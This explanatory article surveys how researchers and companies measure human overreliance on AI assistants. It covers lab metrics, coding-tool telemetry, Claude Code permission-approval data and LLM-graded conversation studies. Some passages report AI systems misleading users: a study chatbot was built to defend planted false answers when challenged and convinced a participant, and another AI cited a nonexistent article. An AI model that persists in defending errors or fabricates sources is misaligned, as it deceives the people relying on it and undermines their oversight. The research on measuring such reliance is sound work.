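# Measuring Overreliance on AI Assistants in Real Use

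## What is overreliance, and why is it hard to see outside the laboratory?

Overreliance on an AI assistant occurs when a person accepts output they should have rejected, or hands over a decision they should have kept. A standard example is a lawyer who files a brief without checking its citations, some of which the assistant made up. The assistants covered here are chatbots, coding tools and similar products that run on large language models, which learn from text and respond to requests in ordinary language. Researchers have mostly studied overreliance in experiments, where they know in advance which answers are wrong. A company that runs an assistant seldom knows which answers are wrong in its users' work, so it has to use product records, conversations, tests with planted errors, periods without the assistant, diaries, and randomized feature releases.

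### The terms and where they come from

Research on overreliance predates AI assistants. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley classified the ways in which people and automation fail together, and later writers kept their terms. "Misuse" meant overreliance on automation, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" meant neglecting automation that would have helped, often because of false alarms. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, gave examples of both. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

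Reliance means using an assistant's output or delegating a task to it, whether or not that is wise. Underreliance, formerly called disuse, means rejecting output that a person should have accepted or keeping a task that they should have delegated. Reliance is a behaviour, whereas Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Either can occur without the other, so a survey about trust cannot replace a measure of reliance. For example, an operator may trust a system but have no time to engage it, and an employee with a deadline may use an assistant that they distrust.

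One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. Another is complacency, or monitoring a system too little because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments and found complacency when manual tasks competed with the automated task for people's attention.

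Dependence is a lasting state in which a person works or copes worse without the assistant than if they had never used it. Any good tool makes people perform better with it than without it, so that gap alone does not show dependence. Emotional reliance is dependence on an assistant for comfort or companionship that harms other relationships or daily life. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish the single failure of judgment from the lasting pattern, since each can occur without the other.

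### How the laboratory measures reliance

The usual experimental design comes from research on human advice. A person answers a question, sees the assistant's advice, and answers again. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and found some form of this sequence in 20. The first answer shows what the person thought alone, and the second shows whether the advice changed it. The experimenter also has the ground truth, which means knowing independently whether an output was correct.

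Suppose a participant answers 100 questions and at first disagrees with the assistant on 40 of them. After seeing the advice, the participant switches to the assistant's answer on 30. The final answers now match the assistant's on 90 questions, but on 60 of those the participant had reached the same answer unaided. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), therefore report two numbers:

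- agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions (here 90%)
- switch fraction = decisions the person changed to match the system ÷ decisions with initial disagreement (here 75%)

The switch fraction isolates the influence of the advice, but it doesn't show whether that influence was good either. To measure that, the experimenter has to split the disagreements by who was right. Suppose the assistant was right in 28 of the 40 disagreements and wrong in 12, and the participant switched in 24 of the 28 and 6 of the 12. In the terms of *Adjust for Trust* (2025), this participant's overreliance is 6 out of 12, or 50%, and underreliance is 4 out of 28, or 14%.

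Weight of advice does the same job for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Someone who guesses 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 240 has a weight of advice of 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it fully. The average depends on how analysts calculate it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, the average weight of advice from a personal AI was 0.41 after the researchers dropped rounds where the advice was very close to the first forecast. A pooled regression on the single-source rounds gave 0.55, because it gave more weight to rounds with a large gap between forecast and advice.

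A simpler table, which doesn't require a first answer, sorts cases by whether the output was right and whether the user accepted it. The counts below are invented.

| | Output right | Output wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User accepted | 810 | 70 | 880 |
| User rejected | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The acceptance rate is the share of all outputs that users accept, which here is 880 out of 1,000, or 88%. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that users reject or correct, which here is 30 out of 100, or 30%. If a second group of users accepted 850 of the right outputs and 30 of the wrong ones, their acceptance rate would also be 88%, but their catch rate would be 70%. Telemetry, a product's automatic record of what its users do, usually supplies only the "Total" column on the right, where the two groups look identical.

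Real counts can be just as misleading. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1. They chose the listings so that the advice was right exactly 75% of the time. One group saw only the model's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, with written explanations. With the added information, acceptance rose from 65% to 74% and correct decisions rose from 62% to 67%, but the catch rate fell from 44% to 35%. Some of that drop could be chance, since a test across all four versions of the interface found no reliable difference in the catch rate. When the researchers pooled the versions, however, showing the separate conclusions did lower the catch rate, from 42% to 36%. People agreed with the model more often but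 became no better at telling its good advice from its bad. A developer who tracked only acceptance, or even accuracy, would have judged the more detailed display a success.

### What appropriate reliance would be

The conventional standard is to accept an AI's output when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. This describes a perfect result, but it causes problems as a standard for people who don't know the correct answer, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. In many experiments, a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that people follow the AI too seldom. Yet when researchers sort the mistakes by the conventional standard, most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people follow the AI too often.

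Guo and colleagues resolve the contradiction by comparing people's decisions with those of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. They define the level of reliance as the probability that a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from their own. Reliance is undefined when the two answers agree. They then divide the shortfall from the rational benchmark into two losses, one from following the AI too often or too rarely overall and the other from following it on the wrong occasions. The distinction matters in the used-car experiment, where accepting every AI verdict would have produced 75% correct decisions, more than any group achieved, because participants overrode good advice about twice as often as bad. They needed a way to tell good advice from bad, since being more sceptical of all advice would have made their results worse.

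Telling cases apart takes effort, and effort has a price. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of fault detection on products such as chocolate bars, makes the point that nobody can judge whether people overrely without first defining how much checking would be optimal. A simple rule supplies the definition. Checking pays when

(chance of error) × (loss if the error gets through) × (chance the check finds it) > (cost of checking)

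Suppose an assistant errs in 2% of its outputs, each error takes 100 minutes to repair later, and a one-minute check finds 80% of errors. Checking an output then avoids an average of 0.02 × 100 × 0.8 = 1.6 minutes of repair. This is a net saving of 0.6 minutes, so a careful user should check. If the error rate falls to 1%, checking avoids only 0.8 minutes of repair, and the same user should skip it. The break-even error rate is 1.25%. Below that rate, a user who accepts a wrong output without checking has made a reasonable decision and been unlucky, although the error falls in the same cell of the table as the lawyer's invented citations.

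People seem to roughly follow this rule. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what a right answer is worth to them. On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking easier. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, described adjusting their checks to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Some also described becoming less careful without noticing, and one became careful again only after the AI had cited an article that did not exist. These self-reports show that light checking can be deliberate, but not that the users judged the error rate or the loss correctly. A user may underestimate the loss when it falls on somebody else,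 such as a client or a patient.

### The three facts a deployment usually lacks

An experiment supplies three things that a product in daily use mostly does not.

The first fact is whether the output was right. Mishra and colleagues needed three automotive experts to settle the correct verdict for each of their listings, even though each was only a yes-or-no question about a car. A company with millions of conversations on every subject cannot do the same for each answer. Without knowing which answers were wrong, it can measure the acceptance rate but not the catch rate.

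A deployment also lacks a record of what the user would have done alone. People often ask an assistant before they have an answer of their own, so researchers have nothing to compare the final answer with. They therefore can't tell whether the assistant led the user into an error or the user would have made the same error alone. Even when they can tell, they disagree on whether the second case counts as overreliance. According to the review by Raees and Papangelis, the older convention counts a person as overreliant if they were wrong, saw wrong advice and stayed wrong. A newer convention, introduced in 2023 and now about as common, excludes this case because the advice changed nothing.

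Finally, the developer does not know what the user did after leaving the product. Someone who copies a paragraph from a chatbot may paste it straight into a report or check every claim first, and the record of the copying is the same in both cases. The consequences of advice about health, money or a career may take weeks to appear, and they do so where the developer cannot see them.

Laboratory experiments establish these three facts under conditions that differ from real use. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices, often crowd workers with no stake in the task, and 7 only simulated the AI. Most of the metrics come from classification tasks with one right answer. Asking for an initial answer also makes participants think before they see the advice, which few products require. A catch rate from such an experiment may be accurate for the experiment but still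 have poor validity, meaning that it doesn't reflect the behaviour of real users well.

### Why conversation makes it harder

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that the laboratory measures themselves fail for conversational assistants, which is a more basic problem than missing data. They give three reasons.

A conversation has no single decision point. A user asks, objects, refines the question and asks again, and by the tenth turn the assistant may have shaped the question as well as the answer. Researchers therefore have no clear points at which to record the user's view before and after the advice, as some study designs require.

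The output is also seldom entirely right or wrong. A long answer can contain true facts and a faulty inference, and the user may keep some sentences and drop others. Ibrahim and colleagues imagine a user who is persuaded by the assistant's argument for option A and then chooses B. Neither a switch fraction nor an agreement fraction can show whether that user relied on the assistant.

The same product also serves many purposes. Code can be tested, but marriage advice has no accepted benchmark, so there is no agreed point at which relying on it becomes excessive.

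The argument is strongest for personal advice and open-ended writing. It is weaker for factual questions, where Ibrahim and colleagues accept that ground truth is still usable, and for products in which the user makes a clear decision, such as a coding tool that offers a suggestion and waits for a keystroke.

Their proposed measures are weaker than their account of the problem. They suggest measuring how much a user changes the assistant's text, tracking reliance from turn to turn, and recording whether users open the sources. These measures show how much users rely on the assistant, but not whether that reliance was wise. They also propose judging by outcomes, defining overreliance as relying on the assistant and failing to achieve the goal. By that definition, a patient who follows sound advice and stays ill has overrelied. Identifying overreliance would also require the second missing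 fact, what would have happened otherwise, which the definition leaves out. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) also argues that nobody can design an outcome measure for every use of these systems, because people use them for so many things.

### Whether better models make the problem fade

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that measuring overreliance becomes more necessary as models improve, even though assistants that rarely err would leave users little wrong output to accept. They argue that the remaining errors will look more convincing and so be harder to detect, while law and society will keep requiring human oversight. They concede that the evidence of harm so far is mostly isolated cases and reported incidents, and they attribute this partly to a lack of valid measures. They may be right, but the lack of measures is not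 evidence that the problem is large.

The checking rule gives the dispute a firmer footing. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models workers who choose how long to check, and predicts that for well-calibrated workers the errors that escape do not become rarer when the model improves, as long as some checking still pays. A worked version shows why. Let q be the error rate and L the loss in minutes, and suppose that each minute of checking finds the same share of whatever errors remain, so that a fraction e^(−αs) escapes after s minutes. The expected cost of an output is then qLe^(−αs) + s. It is lowest when qe^(−αs), the share of outputs with an uncaught error, equals 1/(αL), and the error rate q has dropped out of that expression. With the earlier figures, a loss of 100 minutes and 80% of errors found in the first minute, α is about 1.61 and the results are these:

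| Error rate | Best checking time | Catch rate | Uncaught errors per 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 104 seconds | 94% | 62 |
| 2% | 44 seconds | 69% | 62 |
| 1% | 18 seconds | 38% | 62 |
| 0.5% | none | 0% | 50 |

The model becomes ten times more accurate from the first row to the third, and the user's whole benefit is saved time. The catch rate falls sharply even though nobody in the example is biased or careless, so a falling catch rate is weak evidence of overreliance unless the error rate held steady. Further improvements reduce the number of errors that get through only once errors are so rare that no check is worthwhile, and from that point the optimistic view is right. The constant 62 depends on the assumed shape of the detection curve. *Counting the Bandages* notes that with other shapes, slightly more errors get through as models improve. Its tests used AI reviewers,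 so whether human users behave this way remains open.

The same arithmetic quantifies Ibrahim and colleagues' claim about convincing errors. If a minute of checking finds 40% of errors instead of 80%, the number that escape at a 2% error rate rises from 62 to about 196 per 10,000. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of human review in high-loss fields, adds two further reasons for doubt. Human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare targets, and an increase in volume can outweigh an improvement in accuracy. For example, a regulator that makes half as many mistakes per application, but receives three times as many applications because AI has sped up development, will let through one and a half times as many harmful products.

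So the problem should fade where mistakes are minor and the volume of work is stable, but may well persist where a single error can do serious harm or use is growing quickly. In either case, it becomes harder to measure. At an error rate of one in a thousand, 10,000 outputs contain about ten errors, which is too few to calculate a useful catch rate even if someone could identify all ten.

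## What do records of accepting, editing and approving output show?

Telemetry is the easiest evidence about reliance to collect, because a product records it as it runs. It covers every user and doesn't depend on what people remember or admit, but it doesn't record whether the output was correct. Coding tools have the most detailed telemetry, because a programmer accepts a suggestion with a keystroke and the accepted text stays in a file where the tool can track later changes.

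### How companies compute the signals

Companies and researchers mostly report six signals. In the table, a turn is the work an assistant does between one user message and the next.

| Signal | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | suggestions the user accepted ÷ suggestions the product displayed |
| Edit distance | smallest number of single-character changes that turn the output into the final text ÷ length of the text |
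| Time to decision | time of the user's accept or reject action − time the output appeared |
| Survival | accepted characters or lines still present after a set time ÷ all accepted characters or lines |
| Approval rate | permission prompts the user approved ÷ permission prompts the product displayed |
| Interruption rate | turns in which the user stopped the assistant ÷ all turns |

Small decisions about what to count can change acceptance rates. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023), which describes Meta's internal coding tool CodeCompose, reports an acceptance rate of 22%, but it counts only suggestions that stayed on screen for at least 750 milliseconds, to exclude those that nobody had time to read. GitHub counts code from Copilot, its coding assistant, as accepted when a programmer clicks the Copy button but not when they press Ctrl+C. Its acceptance rate also leaves out edits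 by agents, which carry out a task in many steps and write directly to the user's files, so the rate doesn't cover the work that users delegate most fully.

A high acceptance rate can come from useful suggestions or from users who accept everything without reading it. Companies usually treat a high rate as a good result. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics*, for example, describes it as a sign that suggestions are relevant and useful.

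Some measures track the text after the user accepts it. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), a study of Copilot, counts a suggestion as "mostly unchanged" if its edit distance is below 33%, and checks at intervals from 30 seconds to 10 minutes. If a programmer accepts a 60-character line and then changes 12 characters, the edit distance is 20% and the line counts as mostly unchanged. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. Changing "<" to "<=" may fix a serious bug by adding one character, whereas renaming a variable can change dozens of characters without fixing anything.

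Later edits show that many acceptances are provisional. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) reports an acceptance rate of 65.92% for Ansible Lightspeed, a code completion service for IT automation. Excluding suggestions that users soon deleted or heavily rewrote removes about a quarter of those acceptances and lowers the rate to 49.08%.

Provisional acceptance also makes time to decision a less reliable measure of care. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that programmers using Copilot often accept a suggestion first and check it afterwards, so the time before acceptance misses part of the checking. Writers seem to do something similar. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (Davalos and Zhang, 2026) found that writers paused for a median of 2.8 seconds just after accepting a suggestion, nineteen times their usual interval between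 keystrokes. A long wait before a decision is also ambiguous, since the user may be reading closely or may have left the desk.

How much output survives over a longer period is ambiguous in the same way. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who had chosen to publish their logs. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% reached a commit, a saved version of the project. The share was 65.0% in "vibe coding" sessions, where the agent wrote more than 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% in sessions where person and agent both contributed. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher share in vibe coding sessions could reflect better output or less scrutiny.

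A program that scans code for known weaknesses provides some independent evidence about quality. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in vibe-coded commits, compared with 0.15 in collaborative commits and 0.12 in commits where people wrote all the code. More of the agent's work survived in the sessions where more flaws got through, which favours the explanation that people checked it less carefully. This evidence isn't conclusive, because people may choose vibe coding for different kinds of project.

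In studies that follow code for months, the results can depend on the method of analysis. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) examined this problem with 854,139 lines from 215 software projects. The researchers varied nine choices of method, such as whether to count lines or whole contributions and whether a change of formatting counts as a modification. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents modified code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, sooner than human code. But lines in one project often change together, and after the researchers allowed for this, only 3 of the 22 analyses still found a difference, no more than randomly shuffled labels produced. For code from more closely supervised agents, mostly Copilot, the choices changed the size of the effect but almost never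 its direction. If a company compares how often users undo the work of two products, any difference it finds could therefore come from its method. A programmer may also rewrite a correct line because the project now needs something else.

### What Claude Code users approve and reject

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads files, edits code and runs commands on the user's computer. Under manual review, it asks permission before it acts, and it can also present a plan for the user to approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of plans.

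Anthropic took the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex, though it accepted that most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. It had a reason to favour this reading, because it was announcing that an automated check would replace most of the prompts by default. Careful and careless users can both have a 97% approval rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 prompts are bad. A careful user might reject all 100, along with 200 good ones that looked suspicious. A user who doesn't read the prompts might reject 300 at random, and about 3 of those would be bad, since 1% of all prompts are.

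| | Careful user | Random user |
|---|---|---|
| Bad prompts rejected | 100 | about 3 |
| Good prompts rejected | 200 | about 297 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Catch rate | 100% | about 3% |

The general relation explains why no analysis of the approval rate alone can separate them:

rejection rate = (share of prompts that are bad × catch rate) + (share that are good × share of good prompts rejected)

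Telemetry gives the rejection rate on the left side of the equation, but the three terms on the right are unknown, and many combinations of them give 3%. The catch rate still cannot exceed the rejection rate divided by the share of bad prompts. If 10% of prompts were bad and users rejected only 3% of all prompts, they would have caught at most 30% of the bad ones. If 1% were bad, they could have caught anywhere from none to all of them, so the approval rate would not show how vigilant they were. A high approval rate therefore proves overreliance only if the company knows that bad prompts outnumber rejections.

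A plan contains many choices, and a user may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach. A routine command gives them much less to object to. The 39% figure shows that users don't agree to everything the agent proposes, but it doesn't show that they read permission prompts less closely than plans, because nobody has reported what share of either deserved rejection.

Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that automatically allowed some shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). About 5% allowed any such command. Another 43% allowed all commands that start a language interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent because a script can do almost anything. In addition, 62% had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't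 ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

These standing permissions are better evidence of delegation than the 97% approval rate, because they show that a user has decided to stop reviewing a whole class of actions. They also distort the approval rate. Suppose a user approves 970 of 1,000 prompts, then writes a rule allowing 900 routine commands they had always approved. The next month, the same work produces 100 prompts, and the user approves 70. Their approval rate has fallen from 97% to 70%, although they have allowed and refused the same actions. A user who switches off every prompt is no longer counted in the rate.

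Companies can partly correct for this. Anthropic records whether each permission decision in Claude Code came from a settings file, a one-time approval, a permanent approval or a rejection by the user. It can also tell customers how long each action waited for permission. An analyst can then report live decisions separately from standing rules, and give the share of all actions that no person reviewed.

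### What changes with experience

Records of the same users over time might show whether they are becoming less careful. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, February 2026) grouped people who had joined Claude Code since September 2025 by how many sessions they had completed. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

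Anthropic reads the combination as a change in the style of supervision. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), gives this some support. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, against 5 for a novice. Sessions by users of at least intermediate skill ended in verified success 28–33% of the time, against 15% for novices. People who delegated more did better, which suggests that delegation isn't always careless.

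That evidence is weaker than it looks, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and one sign of success was that the user said they were satisfied. A session could therefore count as a success when the user was satisfied but had missed an error.

The other reading is that users have become less vigilant. People who see dozens of harmless prompts a day learn that approval is nearly always right, stop reading, and eventually turn the prompts off. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, argues this about Cursor, another coding tool, but reports no measurements of how closely people read. Like Anthropic, Cursor was introducing an automated reviewer to replace many of the prompts. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but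 barely exist anywhere else*, a press report on the February study, stressed that experienced users grant agents much more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The rise in interruptions may not reflect closer attention, because Anthropic counts them per turn and longer turns give users more chances to interrupt. If users had a constant 1% chance of interrupting at each action, they would interrupt about 5% of turns with 5 actions, the average for novices in the June research, and about 11% of turns with 12 actions, the average for experts. This is only an illustration, since expertise at a task is not the same as time spent with the product, but it shows that the rate could rise from 5% to 9% even if users watched each action no more closely than before.

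The comparison also mixes different people. Anyone who reached 750 sessions within five months of joining averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have differed from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks. It also notes that the product starts with manual approval turned on, so some of the change may come from people adjusting the settings to their liking.

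An interruption does not necessarily correct an error. When Claude classified 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others came from users who already had what they needed or had changed their minds. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by the analytics firm Jellyfish, reports that the data from its clients' logs cannot separate stopping an agent from giving it more context.

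Counting interruptions also misses most objections. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 4.5% of turns but pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting or rejecting the result or reporting a failure after the agent had finished. Pushback was about as common in vibe coding, where the agent writes nearly all the code, as in other sessions. By that measure, vibe coders were still supervising the agent, yet their commits contained several times as many new vulnerabilities per line. They may have objected to visible failures but missed weaknesses that only a close reading of the code would reveal.

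Both readings can be true, since a user may stop reading prompts but get better at noticing when a task is going wrong. That would be reasonable if bad actions were easy to spot and reverse, but dangerous if a single command could delete a database. To tell which change matters more, a company would need to count the harmful actions each group of users stopped.

### Three attempts to link behaviour to overreliance

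Researchers have begun to test whether patterns in the logs predict a separate measure of reliance. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* comes closest to measuring overreliance itself, because the researchers planted errors in a chatbot's answers. They recruited 77 participants through two universities and gave them three tasks to do with the chatbot, which was built on GPT-4, in up to 15 minutes per trial. Participants ranked 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot gave a wrong ranking, 11 altered facts about the article and 20 false travel details, and it defended these errors when participants challenged them.

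For the summary and trip tasks, the overreliance score was the share of planted errors left in the participant's final work. For the ranking task, it was the change in the participant's error score between working alone and working with the chatbot, rescaled so that the lowest result became 0 and the highest became 1. This score shows who was misled more than others, but a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that someone accepted half the errors.

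A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the records into overlapping windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a neural network and a clustering method to group similar sequences. They obtained 154 clusters and kept 54 in which the average overreliance score also held for test data. Of these, 18 had unusually high or low scores. From them the researchers described five patterns:

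- People with high scores in the travel task pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, while those with low scores pasted one to three times and sometimes edited the result.
- People with low scores in the summary and travel tasks read the task closely at the start.
- In the ranking task, high scorers went back to the chatbot for each item, while low scorers read its answer once and then ranked the items themselves.
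- In the summary task, high scorers moved large blocks of text, while low scorers made small edits in particular places.
- Some high scorers in the ranking task paused, questioned the chatbot's answer and then accepted it.

The last pattern, which covered nine participants, shows how telemetry can mislead. These participants paused for a long time and asked a sceptical follow-up question, which a product would probably record as vigilance, but they then accepted false advice. One reported that the chatbot "convinced me". The design contributed to this result because the chatbot never conceded an error, so questioning it was useless as a check. To catch the error, participants had to consult another source or trust their own judgment.

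Four of the five patterns appeared in only one task each, so a behaviour that signalled overreliance in travel planning didn't necessarily do so in the experiment's other tasks. The researchers say they have too little data for a predictive model, and that the time limit, low motivation or lack of expertise could produce the same behaviours.

Davalos and Zhang had many more sessions but no planted errors. They reanalysed 243 participant records from a programming experiment and 1,447 writing sessions in which people used suggestions from GPT-3. Their baseline was 5.1 million keystrokes that students typed in a 2019 programming course, before such assistants were available. Assistants add text in larger pieces than people type. In the programming data, intervals that contained AI code added 188 characters on average, compared with 51 for the same person's other intervals.

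About 93% of the characters AI contributed to prose remained in the final document, but only 14% of code suggestions remained intact after being accepted. These figures exaggerate the difference, because changing a single character means a code suggestion no longer counts as intact. One explanation for the difference is that code fails visibly when it is wrong, which forces programmers to return to it. The writers had chosen short suggestions that they liked, so keeping them may have been reasonable.

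The researchers then trained a classifier on features such as the size of the largest insertion, the length of pauses and the share of text deleted. It had to separate sessions with little or no AI, ordinary collaboration and wholesale delegation. They had no recordings of wholesale delegation, so they simulated it. In the simulated writing sessions, one to three pasted blocks made up 90–98% of the document, and light edits followed. The classifier detected this behaviour with an F1 score of 0.998 in writing and 0.997 in programming. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct (precision) with the share of true cases found (recall):

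F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The classifier mislabeled only one of 1,447 real writing sessions and one of 219 real programming records as delegation. The near-perfect result mostly reflects the simulation, which specified the large early insertions that the classifier found. On real sessions, the method was much worse at telling light AI use from collaboration, with F1 scores of 0.61 for light use in writing and 0.59 for unaided programming. A person who uncritically accepts one sentence after another would look like any other collaborator. Davalos and Zhang acknowledge this limit and list innocent explanations for a large insertion, such as dictation or drafting in another program.

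Even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms when the behaviour it looks for is rare. Davalos and Zhang tested a rule that flags any writing session with a burst of more than 511 characters. It caught 97% of the simulated delegation and flagged 1.7% of real sessions. If 100 of 10,000 sessions involved wholesale delegation, the rule would find 97 of them and wrongly flag about 168 others, so nearly two-thirds of the flags would be mistakes.

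Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to estimate what the user would have done alone, which telemetry does not record. They split a recorded task into n steps and had GPT-5.2 replace each AI-assisted step with the steps an average person would have taken without AI. If the new sequence has m steps, then

offloading score = (m − n) ÷ m

Suppose a programmer completes a task in 20 steps, 4 of them with AI, and those 4 would have taken 14 steps by hand. Then m is 16 + 14 = 30, and the score is 10 ÷ 30, or 0.33.

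The researchers tested the score on 40 experienced freelance programmers, who built small web applications in either one hour or four. Earlier research had found that time pressure increases reliance, so a valid score should be higher in the one-hour group. The score was 0.451 in the one-hour group and 0.308 in the four-hour group (p = 0.018, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). Simpler measures did not separate the groups reliably. The share of code that came from AI was 15.2% in the one-hour group and 5.2% in the four-hour group, but with only 20 people per group this difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.072). The study is therefore weak evidence for preferring the elaborate score to the simple share.

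A test of whether offloading did harm was less successful. Participants answered ten questions about how their own program worked. Those who offloaded more tended to give slightly worse answers, but the correlation was only −0.145, which could easily be chance among 40 people. It strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded a group with moderate-to-high offloading and good understanding. But they identified that group from the results, and removing people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger. Five of the 11 people in the group said they had used AI for features they couldn't have built themselves, and Padmakumar and colleagues suggest that heavy reliance may be appropriate when it helps someone learn.

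### Would the signals work in a live product?

All three studies validated their signals on short tasks with recruited participants or on simulated behaviour. The log study has the best measure of overreliance but the least realistic error rate. Its chatbot put errors into every task, so pasting without editing nearly always meant accepting something false. In a product where only 2% of outputs are wrong, a warning at every unedited paste would be unnecessary 98% of the time.

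Data access is another obstacle. The browser extension in the log study recorded both the chatbot and the page where participants worked. A chatbot company normally records only its own page, so it would miss the reading and editing that distinguished low scorers. Word processors and coding tools with a built-in assistant can record both the use of the assistant and the user's work. The offloading score needs even more data, since Padmakumar and colleagues computed it from screenshots and a full log of keystrokes and mouse actions.

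Large insertions are the signal most likely to carry over to real use, because any editor that saves its contents about every 45 seconds could detect them. They would indicate that a user had delegated work, but the company would still have to find out whether that was unwise. Pauses, follow-up questions and interruptions are less promising, because each can occur when users check output carefully or when they accept an error.

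A company with an independent way to rate risk could learn more from the approvals it already records. If an automated check rates each command, and users reject 3% of both the harmless and the dangerous ones, they are not telling the two apart, whatever their overall approval rate. If they reject 2% of the harmless commands and 60% of the dangerous ones, they are reading the prompts. This method depends on how accurate the automated check is, and the check may miss the same subtle dangers that users do. A stronger test would plant known errors in the product, as Anthropic did with a dangerous command, and see whether the users whose telemetry looks careless are the ones who miss them. None of the three studies did this in a live product.

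## What can be learned from the conversations themselves?

Chat logs contain evidence that telemetry lacks, because users sometimes write that they doubt an answer, that they sent the message the assistant drafted, or that they can't decide anything without the assistant. Nobody can read millions of logs, so companies have a language model rate each conversation against written criteria. This produces a count of conversations in which a behaviour is visible. But much of what users do never appears in the chat, and serious dependence is so rare that the grader's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

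### How a language model grades a conversation

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest published study of this kind, analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. It looked for "disempowerment", defined as a person having inaccurate beliefs, making value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their values. The concept overlaps with overreliance because it can include people who believe false claims from an assistant or let it script a breakup.

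The researchers first wrote a scale for each trait. Each scale has four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), with examples and a list of things that don't count. To set the boundaries between levels, they had a Claude model present possible cases to a researcher until the boundaries were clear. Three scales cover the potential for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions. Four more cover "amplifying factors" that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, reliance and dependency, and personal vulnerability.

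Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, then screened out conversations with nothing to grade, such as debugging sessions and simple factual questions, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. It kept 110,233 of 1,499,397 conversations, or 7.35%.

Claude Opus 4.5, a larger model, then rated each remaining conversation on the scales. Where it found moderate or severe potential for distortion, it also checked for signs that the user had adopted the belief or taken the action. It also described the behaviour in each conversation, and software grouped and summarized these descriptions so that researchers could study patterns without reading the conversations.

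To validate the ratings, one person labelled 50 other conversations on all seven scales. Opus matched 74% of the 350 human labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. The researchers tested the screen by running the full classification on 5,000 conversations. The screen would have discarded 12% of those that Opus rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

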